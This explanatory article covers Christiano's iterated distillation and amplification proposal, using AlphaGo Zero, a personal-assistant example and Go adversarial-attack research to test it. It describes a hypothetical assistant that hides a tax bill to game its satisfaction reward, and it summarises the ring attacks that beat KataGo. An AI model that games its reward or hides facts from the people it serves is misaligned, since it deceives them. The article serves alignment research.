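# Robert Miles's video on iterated distillation and amplification

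## What is the video, and what problem does it address?

*How to Keep Improving When You're Better Than Any Teacher - Iterated Distillation and Amplification* is a 2019 YouTube video by Robert Miles, who explains AI safety research to a general audience. Miles presents a proposal by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, for training AI systems that exceed human ability and still do what people want. The proposal is called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), or iterated amplification. In IDA, people use an AI system to help them make better decisions than they could make alone, train a new system to imitate those decisions, and start again with the new system. Miles's example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go without studying human games and became stronger than any human player.

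Miles studied computer science at the University of Nottingham, according to the notes for an interview on the podcast Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show. His channel description, as reproduced on the listing site Upcarta, begins "Videos about Artificial Intelligence Safety Research, for everyone." Miles said in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021), that viewers' donations and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund paid for his work, so he did not have to chase views. He also thought that people overestimate how much a presenter has to simplify. That may be why he gave a whole video to a training scheme that Christiano developed at OpenAI, which had so far explored it only "in a preliminary way".

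### The limit that a teacher sets

A person can teach a machine a task by demonstrating it for the machine to copy, or by grading the machine's attempts.

Suppose a Go teacher writes down a move for each of ten thousand positions, and an engineer trains a program to predict those moves. The program scores best when it always agrees with the teacher, so where the teacher blundered, a better move counts as an error. The program learns what researchers call a policy, a rule that takes a situation, such as a Go position, and gives a move or a probability for each move. This training pushes the program's policy toward the teacher's but never past it.

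Human grading can train a system to do more than people can demonstrate, since people can often recognise good work that they could not produce. Someone who would never have found a proof may still be able to check it. But someone who reads no Japanese can grade a translation from Japanese only on how well the English reads, and a system that learns from those grades will get better at fluent English whether or not the translation is accurate. The abstract of the research paper on iterated amplification states more generally that human demonstrations and judgments fail as a training signal once a task is too complicated for a person to evaluate directly. OpenAI described the method's target as tasks "beyond human ability to directly perform or judge", which covers the limits of both demonstration and grading.

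An engineer can also leave the teacher out and reward results. This is the usual form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever led to a higher reward. Wei, in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, treats it as the only way past the teacher: imitation has to come first, but a learner that is to do better must then practise on its own attempts and play to its own strengths. (Wei means this as advice for people too.)

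Rewarding results works very well in Go, because the rules determine who has won and the players care about nothing else. Most tasks that people want done have no such score. Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) identifies this as a key source of safety concerns, because reinforcement learning needs a reward function (a formula or procedure that assigns the reward) and it is unclear where to get one that faithfully tracks what people care about.

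### A personal assistant, trained broadly or narrowly

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described the resulting dilemma in a 2018 guest post summarising Christiano's proposal. Cotra's example is an AI system that has to learn to be a good personal assistant. Cotra assumes the system is so capable that it would become far better at the job than any human if someone could write down exactly what makes a good assistant and train the system to maximise that. Since nobody can write that down, the developer has to pick some other training signal, and Cotra arranges the options from broad to narrow.

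| Training method | What the assistant learns from | Place in the range |
|---|---|---|
| Broad reinforcement learning | Occasional rewards for how satisfied people are with the eventual results | Broad |
| Broad inverse reinforcement learning | People's behaviour, as evidence of their deep, long-term values | Broad |
| Narrow reinforcement learning | Frequent grades for how reasonable each action looks | Narrow |
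| Narrow inverse reinforcement learning | People's behaviour, as evidence of their near-term aims | Narrow |
| Imitation learning | Examples of how an expert does the job | Generally the narrowest |

With a broad method, the assistant can discover strategies that no human assistant has thought of. But it pursues a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the client wants. Suppose the reward is the client's satisfaction score at the end of each month. The assistant can raise the score by running the diary well, but also by holding back news of an unpaid tax bill until the survey is over. Cotra claims that even a proxy that is almost right may reach its maximum in a situation that is disastrous by the client's own values.

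How much this matters depends on how capable the system is. A weak assistant would probably never find the trick with the tax bill. Miles said in the interview with Clearer Thinking that a weak system can be misaligned without causing a huge problem. "Aligned" here has Christiano's sense, that the system is trying to do what its user or overseer wants, though it may still do the job badly.

The narrow methods keep the assistant close to what people already do. An assistant that imitates a good human secretary writes emails and plans meetings as the secretary would, and its mistakes should mostly be ones the secretary would make. Cotra thinks this greatly reduces the risk of misalignment but does not remove it. The drawback is that the assistant gets no better than the secretary.

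The line between narrow and broad is less firm than the table suggests, as an exchange under Cotra's post brought out. One reader worried that an assistant rewarded for reasonable-looking actions might bring about situations in which some action looks especially reasonable, like a villain who creates a public threat in order to defeat it. Another commenter proposed a reward without this flaw. Let *V*(*s*) be a person's answer to the question of how good situation *s* seems. An action that leads from situation *s*₀ to situation *s*₁ then earns

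*V*(*s*₁) − *V*(*s*₀),

so that creating a threat costs as much as removing it brings in. But over a run of *T* actions the intermediate terms cancel, and the total comes to

*V*(*s*ₜ) − *V*(*s*₀), with *t* = *T*.

The starting situation is fixed, so an assistant that maximises the total also maximises how good the final situation seems to the person. This again rewards outcomes, which narrow training was supposed to avoid. The reply was that optimising a person's judgment over a short time is acceptable. That seems right as far as it goes, since a person can usually follow what one or two actions do and does not have to judge a long, opaque plan by its visible results. But it means that whether training is "narrow" depends partly on how far ahead the system optimises.

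If developers can align only systems that narrowly copy human behaviour, Cotra asks, how can they build an aligned system that is much more capable than the best humans?

### Amplification and distillation

Christiano's answer starts from the fact that even a perfect copy of a human can run much faster than the human, and many copies can run at once. A secretary with a hundred tireless copies of themselves could give one the lunch order and another the household budget, and get decent answers in moments. Together, they should make better decisions than the secretary alone, although no single copy is cleverer than the secretary.

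Amplification means using a model many times inside a slower process that decides better than the model does alone. Distillation means training a fast model to reproduce that process's decisions. *Iterated Distillation-Amplification, Gato, and Proto-AGI [Re-Explained]*, an introduction for newcomers, gives an everyday example in which a person wants a friend, who is not even a decent author, to write great novels. When asked for an epic fantasy, the friend writes a poor sentence or two.

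The person could still get a readable book out of this friend by asking for less at a time. The friend suggests twenty plots, and the person keeps the best one. The friend then outlines it, drafts one scene, lists what is wrong with the scene, and redrafts it. This slow process, called amplification, produces a better result than anything the friend could write in one go. In the next step, called distillation, the friend studies the finished chapters alongside the short requests they answer, and practises until able to write a chapter of about that quality directly from the request. The person then starts the next book with the improved friend.

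The proposal is supposed to get around the teacher's limit by having the person only choose among plots and judge single scenes, rather than write a great novel or grade a whole one. It relies on Cotra's explicit assumption that some people, given enough time, memory and assistants about as able as themselves, could work through any problem that a more intelligent system could solve. This is already doubtful for novels, because a hundred competent scenes may not make a great book.

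The trade-off between ability and alignment may also reappear as longer development time. In the discussion under a reprint of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, one commenter argued that safe distillation would have to use restricted training methods that people can trust, and that unrestricted methods would probably do much better. The commenter imagined OpenAI building an AI system with general human-level abilities as fast as it could on a budget of $10 million a year. They gave a 5% chance that an aligned system built by IDA would take at most twice as long, a 30% chance that it would take at most ten times as long, and a 60% chance that it would take at most a hundred times as long. These are one person's guesses, and they rest on a narrower definition of IDA than Christiano's. The commenter still considered the approach perhaps the most promising one available, and wanted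 governance measures to go with it. Christiano was more hopeful. In another post from 2017, which the commenter quotes, he put the chance that the basic strategy could eventually train benign agents at the state of the art at "perhaps as high as 50%".

### Where the comparison with AlphaGo Zero comes from

DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero on 18 October 2017, and Christiano published his post about it the next day. He wrote that the program "happens to be" a proof of concept for a promising alignment strategy. He already had the strategy, and AlphaGo Zero gave him a working example of its structure.

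Christiano saw a resemblance to AlphaGo Zero, which picks its moves by a computationally intensive search through possible continuations and trains a network to predict what the search will choose. He suggested that outside Go, a question-answering system might take the role of the network. A larger process could call on the system several times, first to break a question into pieces and then to answer each piece, and training could teach the system to give the final answer directly. Christiano did not propose using AlphaGo Zero's search itself outside Go. He said that using it to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, but that letting a nearly aligned system think longer might.

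In that post Christiano calls the method "iterated capability amplification" and does not use the word distillation. The name iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) comes from Cotra's guest post. Cotra also devotes a section to AlphaGo Zero as the core analogy, labeling its search as amplification and its training as distillation, and adds the personal assistant example. She emphasizes the human's role more than Christiano's short post does, since amplification is a fixed algorithm in AlphaGo Zero but a person directs it in IDA.

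Miles took the example from Christiano and, judging by the title, the name from Cotra. Their posts describe the human as an expert or an overseer, not a teacher, so the teacher framing seems to be Miles's own. It makes the problem easy to grasp, since everyone has had a teacher, but it covers only the part of Cotra's question about getting better and leaves alignment out of the title. Chi Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, a longer guide to the proposal, lists the video beside Cotra's post and describes both as easy to understand but limited in scope and short on detail.

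## How does the AlphaGo Zero example explain iterated distillation and amplification?

Miles may have borrowed the "teacher" in the video's title from DeepMind. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced a program that "becomes its own teacher". A program that starts with no knowledge of Go can teach itself because it usually plays better when it looks ahead than when it moves at once, so its slow play can serve as a lesson for its quick play. IDA applies the same method to other tasks.

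### How AlphaGo Zero chooses a move

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network. Its input is the current position and the moves that led to it. It outputs a list *p* of probabilities, one for each move, and a value estimate *v*, which predicts who will win. In training, a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, so a *v* of 0.2 corresponds to roughly a 60% chance of winning.

The program does not play straight from *p*. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a method of looking ahead that spends most of its effort on the lines of play that seem most promising. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave it 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a path through the positions that the search has already explored. At every step it takes the move with the highest *Q*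 + *U*, where

*U* = *k* · *P* · √(total visits) / (1 + *N*).

*Q* is the average value estimate of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. *P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of simulations that have tried it, and the total is the number of visits to all moves from that position. The constant *k* sets how much the search explores. When a simulation arrives at a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the search includes the result in the average for every move on the path. AlphaGo Zero relies on *v* at this point, whereas older Go programs would have played a fast random game to the end.

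Suppose that a position offers three moves, A, B and C, and that the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After 16 simulations, with *k* = 1, the search might stand like this:

| Move | *P* | Visits *N* | Average value *Q* | *U* | *Q* + *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.2 | 3 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The seventeenth simulation tries B. The network initially rated A highest, but B has led to better positions so far. If that continues, B will get most of the visits.

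If the 1,600 simulations end up as 400 for A, 1,000 for B and 200 for C, dividing by 1,600 gives a new set of probabilities, π = (0.25, 0.625, 0.125). This is the amplified policy. It comes from the same network as *p*, but from about 1,600 uses of it. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program draws its move at random according to π to give it varied positions to learn from. After that, it always plays the move with the most simulations. The search also adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the position where the search starts, so that a move the network wrongly dismisses still has a chance.

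### One update of the network

The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules decide the winner. Every position in the game then has a result *z*, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

(*z* − *v*)² − π · log *p* + *c*‖θ‖².

The squared difference is small when the value estimate is close to the actual result. The cross-entropy, −π · log *p*, is lowest when *p* equals π. The remaining term penalizes large weights to keep the network from fitting the quirks of particular games.

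In the example, the policy term is

−(0.25 ln 0.5 + 0.625 ln 0.3 + 0.125 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.127.

The cross-entropy term cannot fall to zero, because π spreads its probability over three moves. If *p* matched π exactly, the term would be 0.900, so training can reduce it by at most 0.227. With *v* = 0.2 and a win, the value term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. After a loss, it would have been (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44.

The network computes a raw score for each move and turns the scores into probabilities. To reduce the policy term, training changes the three scores in proportion to π − *p*, which is (−0.25, +0.325, −0.075). If one step changed the scores by these amounts, *p* would become about (0.39, 0.42, 0.19), and the policy term would drop to 0.986. B would then be the network's first choice without any search. The value estimate also rises, since the player won. Real steps are much smaller, and each one averages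 over 2,048 positions, because the same weights have to work for every position on the board. Averaging also matters for *z*, because a player may win from a bad position when the opponent blunders later, and only the results of many games show what the position is worth.

This is distillation because the network learns to give immediately the answer that the search took 1,600 simulations to find. The next search then starts from a better *p* and *v* and can focus on finer choices, so π improves as well. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano described *p* as chasing a moving target. This process would end at a fixed point, where the search no longer changes the network's probabilities.

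DeepMind tested whether each new network was better than the best one so far before using it to produce training games. After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the current best and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. An equally strong network would pass this test by luck only about 2% of the time.

Improving a policy by search and then training it to imitate the search is called expert iteration. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) write the expert iteration loss with an adjustable weight on the value term. When that weight is zero, the loss only trains the policy to imitate the search. This is close to the simplest version of Christiano's scheme, where training produces a single policy and no value estimate.

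Molfetta and colleagues also show that lessons from a search can be useful outside the game that produced them. They turned search records from board games into written reasoning about the chosen move, an alternative and the opponent's likely reply, then trained language models on the text. One small model's average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6. They distilled the search into language models but never used those models to strengthen the search, so the process did not form a loop like AlphaGo Zero's.

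### What the loop achieved

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero twice, each time from random play. The first run took about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. The second run used a larger network and took about 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won by 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

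Another comparison illustrates the limit that a teacher sets. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network did, and it played better at first, but within 24 hours the self-taught player was beating it. AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from people. After three hours it focused greedily on capturing stones, like a beginner, and by 19 hours it showed a grasp of territory and influence. But it understood ladders, a capturing sequence that people learn in their first lessons, only much later.

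The ratings after the second run separate the network's strength from what the search adds. They use the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. Every program that used search had five seconds per move.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network and search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
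| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |

Without lookahead, the network came within 100 points of AlphaGo Fan, which searched using 176 graphics processors. Distillation had therefore captured much of the benefit of search in the network, but not all of it, since search still added 2,130 points at the end of training. That gap is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a distilled model will be about as good as the process it imitates.

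The AI researcher Eric Jang, who set out to rebuild the program, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2026 that AI coding help and a few thousand dollars of rented computing are now enough to do what once took DeepMind a whole team and millions of dollars.

### From Go to a personal assistant

In IDA, a person with AI helpers takes the place of the tree search. Cotra's guest post puts the whole scheme into a few lines of pseudocode, in which *H* is the human and *A* the AI system:

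```
def IDA(H):
    A <- random initialization
    repeat:
        A <- Distill(Amplify(H, A))
```

`Amplify` and `Distill` are the two steps described earlier, and `Distill` may use only narrow, reliable training methods. The overseer is the person, or the person with AI assistants, whose judgments train the next model. On the first pass, *A* is random and no help, so the overseer is in effect *H* alone. This pass produces the first usable assistant, which Cotra calls *A*[0].

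The personal assistant is first trained to imitate *H*. Cotra assumes a much more powerful kind of imitation learning than existed in 2018, so that *A*[0] comes close to human ability.

In the first round of amplification, a client asks *H* to arrange a two-day visit by six colleagues from abroad. *H* asks one copy of *A*[0] to find dates, another to compare hotels and a third to check the budget. The best dates clash with a trade fair that has doubled hotel prices, so *H* moves the visit by a week and writes the plan. *H* could have done all this alone, but more slowly and perhaps without noticing the fair. The request and the finished plan become a training example. After training on many such examples, *A*[1] can produce a plan of this quality directly from the request.

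In the second round, the client wants to move the whole office to another city. *H* can now delegate bigger tasks. One copy of *A*[1] looks for premises, another plans the staff's moves, and a third works through the contracts that have to end. Each task is about as hard as the whole visit was in the first round. *H* compares the results, sees that the cheapest building would give half the staff a long commute, and asks for the cost of an alternative. *A*[2] then learns to produce the complete plan for the move.

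In theory, the growth can be fast. If *A*[0] does the work of one person and *H* always uses three copies, the first amplified team does the work of 1 + 3 = 4 people. *A*[1] imitates that team, so the second team does the work of 1 + 3 × 4 = 13. After ten rounds, the team does the work of 88,573 people. This assumes that distillation loses nothing, which was not true in Go, and that the task can use that many people. The client would only have to run the final model, which should cost about as much as running any other model of its size. Cotra leaves open how much training would cost.

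Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the scheme into a concrete procedure for answering questions. The human *H* thinks of a helpful subquestion, the model *X* answers it, and after a fixed number of these exchanges *H* answers the original question. Four processes run at the same time:

- *H* answers questions with help from *X*, and the system records each of *H*'s decisions.
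- A second model, *H*′, learns to predict those decisions.
- *H*′ takes over *H*'s role and, together with *X*, answers many more questions.
- *X* learns to give these final answers directly, without the subquestions.

*H*′ saves human effort because it only has to learn how a person splits up questions and combines answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning to answer hard questions directly. (In the paper's experiments, a hand-written algorithm stood in for the human.) *X* improves gradually rather than in separate rounds. At first its answers are useless, and it can learn only the answers to simple questions that *H* can answer alone. Once *X* has learned those, *H* can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and *X* then learns these answers too. AlphaGo Zero's playing, training and testing also ran in parallel, so the numbered rounds just make both systems easier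 to explain.

According to Christiano and colleagues, the goal is implicit in how the human chooses subquestions and combines the answers. No one gives *X* a definition of a good answer, and there is no final score to provide one, as there is in Go. When *H* rejects the building with the long commute, *A*[2] learns something about office moves and about what *H* cares about.

### What has to hold

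Cotra lists three conditions, and considers them necessary but probably not sufficient.

**Distillation must preserve alignment.** If the overseer is aligned, training must produce a faster system that behaves as the overseer would, without picking up aims of its own or losing anything important that the overseer values. One commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* thought this was the hardest part of the approach, since ordinary supervised learning does not guarantee it. Another reply pointed to methods for improving a model's worst-case behaviour, such as training it on inputs chosen to make it fail.

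The safety of IDA depends largely on what "distill" means in practice. A commenter under Cotra's post considered IDA safe if each new model imitates the amplified overseer's output, but unsafe if the model learns to maximise rewards from the overseer. The 2018 paper uses imitation in its experiments but suggests that many important applications would need a learned reward. With such a reward, the assistant could again hide a tax bill to protect its satisfaction score, although it would have to fool a person with many capable helpers.

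**Amplification preserves alignment.** There must be a way to combine many calls to an aligned assistant without introducing harmful aims. Cotra hopes this is possible because each copy still acts as a human assistant would. This reasoning is more convincing in the first round than in later ones. *H* could have checked the hotel prices personally, but by the second round *H* has to trust an analysis of the contracts that would have taken a team to produce.

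The argument is like a proof by induction. If *A*[0] is aligned and both steps always preserve alignment, every later model is aligned too. Both steps must therefore be very reliable. If each step had an independent 99% chance of preserving alignment, the chance of preserving it through ten rounds would be only about 82%.

Iterated distillation and amplification assumes that people can keep amplifying themselves, and that some people can solve any problem by delegating. This is already doubtful for novels, and nothing in the loop makes it true. In Go, a longer search usually finds a better move, and DeepMind could measure the gain by playing matches. It is an empirical question whether a person with a thousand assistants can find a scientific idea that none of them would have had alone. When Cotra wrote, the non-profit Ought was gathering evidence on this.

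Christiano and colleagues add that, in practice, the training questions have to cover the subquestions that come up along the way as well as the questions people ultimately care about. An assistant that had only practised planning whole office moves might be no use when *H* asks it which contracts end in June.

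## How accurate is the comparison?

The video's description of AlphaGo Zero is mostly accurate, but the example could still mislead if Go is a poor model of alignment.

### Christiano's description of the program

Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* explains the program in a few sentences. A reader who compared them with DeepMind's paper had two objections.

Christiano writes that supervised learning trains both *p* and *v*, and introduces the search with the words "Once we have these two functions". This sounds as if training comes first and search comes later. AlphaGo Fan did work that way, using tree search only when it played. AlphaGo Zero starts with random versions of both functions and searches throughout its training. DeepMind also stresses that AlphaGo Zero learned by reinforcement learning alone.

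Christiano's wording is defensible for a single update, because fitting the network to the targets π and *z* is supervised learning. The whole process is reinforcement learning, because the program produces the targets by playing. Christiano goes on to say that *p* chases a moving target, so he had the loop right even if his sentences suggest the wrong order.

The other objection concerns Christiano's remark that AlphaGo Zero's amplification consists of the tree search plus "using a rollout to see who wins". Older Go programs evaluated positions with rollouts, which are fast random games. AlphaGo Zero's search doesn't use them, so the remark is wrong by DeepMind's terminology. But Christiano is amplifying the pair (*p*, *v*), so he needs something better than each. The search provides π, which is better than *p*, and playing the game to the end provides the actual result, *z*, which corrects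 *v*. If "rollout" means that game, the remark fits the training method exactly. The reader considered a similar interpretation and rejected it, perhaps too quickly.

Chi Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* makes the mistake more clearly, giving a simplified account in which the search plays out entire games. It then recommends Miles's video for a visual explanation. Neither mistake would undermine the video's lesson, which requires only a slow search and a fast network that learns from it.

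Nguyen's guide also presents IDA as a safe version of self-play. Christiano replied in a comment that expert iteration is "orthogonal to self-play", and that he thought MuZero, a later DeepMind program, used it in single-player games. AlphaGo Zero plays itself because Go needs two players. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, explains in AI Podcast Clips' *AlphaZero and Self Play (David Silver, DeepMind)* that MuZero isn't given the rules. It learns Atari games by trial and error and is told the score at the end. The method can therefore work without an opponent or the rules, but all these programs still learn from a score.

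### The missing score

IDA has no such score, and Christiano and colleagues call this the key difference between their method and expert iteration. In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), Christiano and Dario Amodei explain that expert iteration strengthens an existing signal, whereas IDA has to create one.

The score matters because the program's evaluation cannot change it. If AlphaGo Zero predicts a win with high confidence and loses, training lowers its value estimate. Now suppose that *H* wrongly believes the landlord of the new office will pay for repairs, and every copy of *A*[1] gives the same wrong answer. *H* asks about repairs, gets the expected answer, and approves a budget without them. *A*[2] learns from this budget. Another round of amplification will not correct the mistake, because every copy *H* could ask repeats it, so the loop has reached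 a fixed point at the wrong answer.

The client will discover the mistake when the roof leaks. Developers could train on this kind of feedback, but Christiano and colleagues point out that learning from long-term feedback is very slow. For a transit system, they imagine waiting ten years for each new data point.

The person in IDA also has to decide how to divide up each new task, which a fixed search does not. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a transit system. The person might ask how useful each design is, what it costs and what could go wrong, and then split the question of usefulness into capacity, delays and travel times. Someone still has to decide whether a cheaper line is worth having if it serves fewer people. A Go program doesn't have to make this kind of decision, because the rules define winning.

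Christiano and colleagues expect people to manage this well enough. If ten copies of *X* working together do only 10% better than one copy, *X* can still learn from the group. The copies can also work one after another, and they avoid the office politics of human teams. This shows that one round can help, but not that later rounds will keep helping. If the first round improved the system by 10% and each later round by half as much as the one before, the system would never get more than about 21% better than it was at the start. In *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights*, a researcher says they found the case for splitting up supervision less compelling over time.

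### Can search repair the network's mistakes?

People usually measure a Go program only by how often it wins, which does not distinguish ability from alignment. In *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, Alex Mennen (2018) proposed a way to separate them. A program that tries to win but loses to moderately skilled players is aligned but weak. Adding a tree search to a network that values positions more or less arbitrarily would produce a capable but misaligned program, which would steer the game skilfully toward whatever positions the network rated highly.

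AlphaGo Zero does a little of this whenever its network overrates a bad position. Suppose the network gives a value of 0.8 to a position that is actually lost. The search heads for it, and the first simulation to arrive reports 0.8. If the next nine simulations look further ahead and report −0.4 on average, the position's average falls to

(0.8 − 9 × 0.4) / 10 = −0.28,

and the search turns to other moves. Mennen therefore argues that search increases both ability and alignment. Training the network should reduce both, since the network only approximates the search, but AlphaGo Zero improved overall, so the search must have gained more than the training lost. On this view, distillation in IDA may damage alignment somewhat, as long as the next amplification repairs the damage. That is easier to achieve than Cotra's condition that distillation preserve alignment.

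The search corrects the mistake only if the network evaluates the later positions more accurately than the first one. If it makes the same error on them and gives them 0.7 on average, the first position's average stays at 0.71 and the mistake remains.

Silver calls such mistakes "delusions" in the interview with AI Podcast Clips, and says AlphaGo had them. His remedy was more reinforcement learning, in which the program loses a game it had rated as winning and corrects its evaluation. IDA cannot copy this remedy because it needs the result of the game, whereas Mennen's repair works by looking ahead. Silver also agreed that correcting one error can lead to others. He expected progress to continue anyway, because in theory a program that could store every position in a table would reach perfect play. But Go has around 10¹⁷⁰ positions, far too many for any computer to store.

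In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) measured how close this kind of training comes to perfect play in games that a computer can solve exactly. They used the method of AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess. In Connect Four, their program agreed with the solver on 78.5% of moves but made at least one mistake in each of 60 games. The solver ranks faster wins higher, so some of these mistakes may just have been slower wins. In Chomp, players take bites out of a grid, and whoever has to take the poisoned corner loses. On a 10 × 11 board, the program found a best move only 47% of the time when there was one. Training on who had won was not enough for perfect play in Chomp, but after Kong and colleagues added the solver's best moves to the training signal, the program played all 60 games on that board perfectly.

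### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

These programs played against themselves, so no opponent was looking for their weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo learns from self-play and tree search, as AlphaGo Zero did. The opponent practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and used the copy's network to predict KataGo's replies.

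The attacking program won 97% of its games against KataGo, although amateurs can easily beat the attacker. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group and then captures the ring, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick and used it without a computer to beat several superhuman programs. The attack can succeed even when KataGo runs 10 million simulations per move, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 1,600.

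A commenter under *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later attacks by the research organisation FAR.AI, wondered whether the network rates the disastrous line of play so low that the search never finds it. This could happen under the formula for *U*. If the network gives the attacker's key move a probability of 0.0001, and *k* is 1, the untried move has a *U* of only 0.0064 after 4,096 visits to the position. The search will ignore it as long as other moves look slightly better.

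In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, starts a small share of the training games from positions typical of the attack. For the second, the researchers trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained or fine-tuned attackers against each defended program.

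| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with training on attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's December 2023 version needs only about 64 simulations per move to play at a superhuman level, so the defended versions had far more search than they needed to beat people. After the nine rounds, the defender could beat every earlier attacker, but not the last one. All these attacks used rings. Tseng and colleagues report that the variations look minor to people and are about equally easy to defend against, yet the program did not carry over what it had learned from one to the next. They suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays opponents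 as strong as itself may never explore such positions.

More search did help against some attacks. Another newly trained attacker beat the nine-round defender 81% of the time when the defender used 512 simulations per move, but only 4% of the time when it used 4,096. In December 2025, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* still cited the original attack as evidence that programs of this kind are easy to trick.

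Mennen's argument therefore holds for many mistakes but not all. Search can correct an error that looking ahead reveals, and further training can correct one that makes the program lose games. The ring error persisted for years despite both because it rarely came up in self-play.

Whether this counts against alignment depends on the definition. Mennen treats wrong values as misalignment. By Christiano's definition, KataGo is still aligned, because it is trying to win but misjudges rings. IDA also has a person in the loop, which would have helped here, since people can teach beginners to avoid the trap. But in later rounds, the assistants may make mistakes in work that the person no longer understands.

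### Small failures over many rounds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and critic of Christiano's proposal, accepted in 2018 that an exact imitation of a human would be as aligned as that human, but he did not think this was true of a system that learns to maximise a human's approval. Real imitations are not exact, however, and IDA builds each system from copies of the one before, so small failures of alignment could accumulate.

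A simple model shows what the disagreement is about. Let *e*ₙ be the amount of misalignment after round *n*, in arbitrary units. Each distillation adds 1 unit, and each amplification multiplies the existing misalignment by *m*:

*e*ₙ₊₁ = *m* · *e*ₙ + 1.

Starting from zero, ten rounds with *m* = 0.5 give a misalignment of about 2, and more rounds never push it above 2. With *m* = 1 it reaches 10, and with *m* = 1.5 it reaches about 113. Mennen hopes that *m* is below 1, while Yudkowsky worries that combining many slightly wrong copies could push it above 1. The Go example can't show which is right for IDA, because game results help keep AlphaGo Zero's errors down.

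Christiano replied that IDA is meant to preserve alignment from one round to the next, so that an aligned overseer is always nearly as capable as the system in training and IDA never has to align a very powerful system all at once. He did not claim that this makes the problem easy. Buck Shlegeris, Christiano's co-author on the 2018 paper, guessed that Yudkowsky would answer that an aligned system with an IQ of 199 would be very useful for building one with an IQ of 200, but that nobody is likely to have it. On this view, even the first, unintelligent aligned system would have to come from a learning method so powerful that it might produce harmful aims of its own.

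An important difference is that AlphaGo Zero can safely start with random moves, because the worst it can do is lose at Go, while Cotra's version of IDA needs a first assistant close to human ability. If that assistant is already misaligned, a small gap between rounds does not help.

In his comments on *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, Christiano also narrowed what the rounds have to preserve, writing that IDA is meant to prevent intentional catastrophic actions, not catastrophic mistakes. An assistant that forgets the repair budget can still be aligned, and people can choose not to use it where a mistake would be disastrous. This answers part of the objection, but every distillation still has to preserve the assistant's aims.

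Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to make it fail, might make distillation safer, but the Go defences show that it is hard. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing, but in their nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. They suggest that relaxed adversarial training, a variant that Christiano and others have proposed, might reduce the computing needed to find attacks.

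### The experiments of 2018

Christiano and colleagues tested whether iterated amplification could learn at all without an external reward. They chose five small problems with known answers and hid the answers from the model during training. The problems included finding the shortest path between two points in a network and summing a function's values over inputs that match a pattern.

In another problem, a rule σ sends each of 64 items to one of the 64, with no two sent to the same one. The task is to find where an item *x* ends up after *k* applications of the rule. A short algorithm took the human's place and split each question in half. To find σ¹³(*x*), it queried the model *X* for *y* = σ⁶(*x*), then for *z* = σ⁶(*y*), and finally looked up σ(*z*). Single-step lookups were always correct. *X* first learned to apply the rule two or three times, then progressively more, up to 63.

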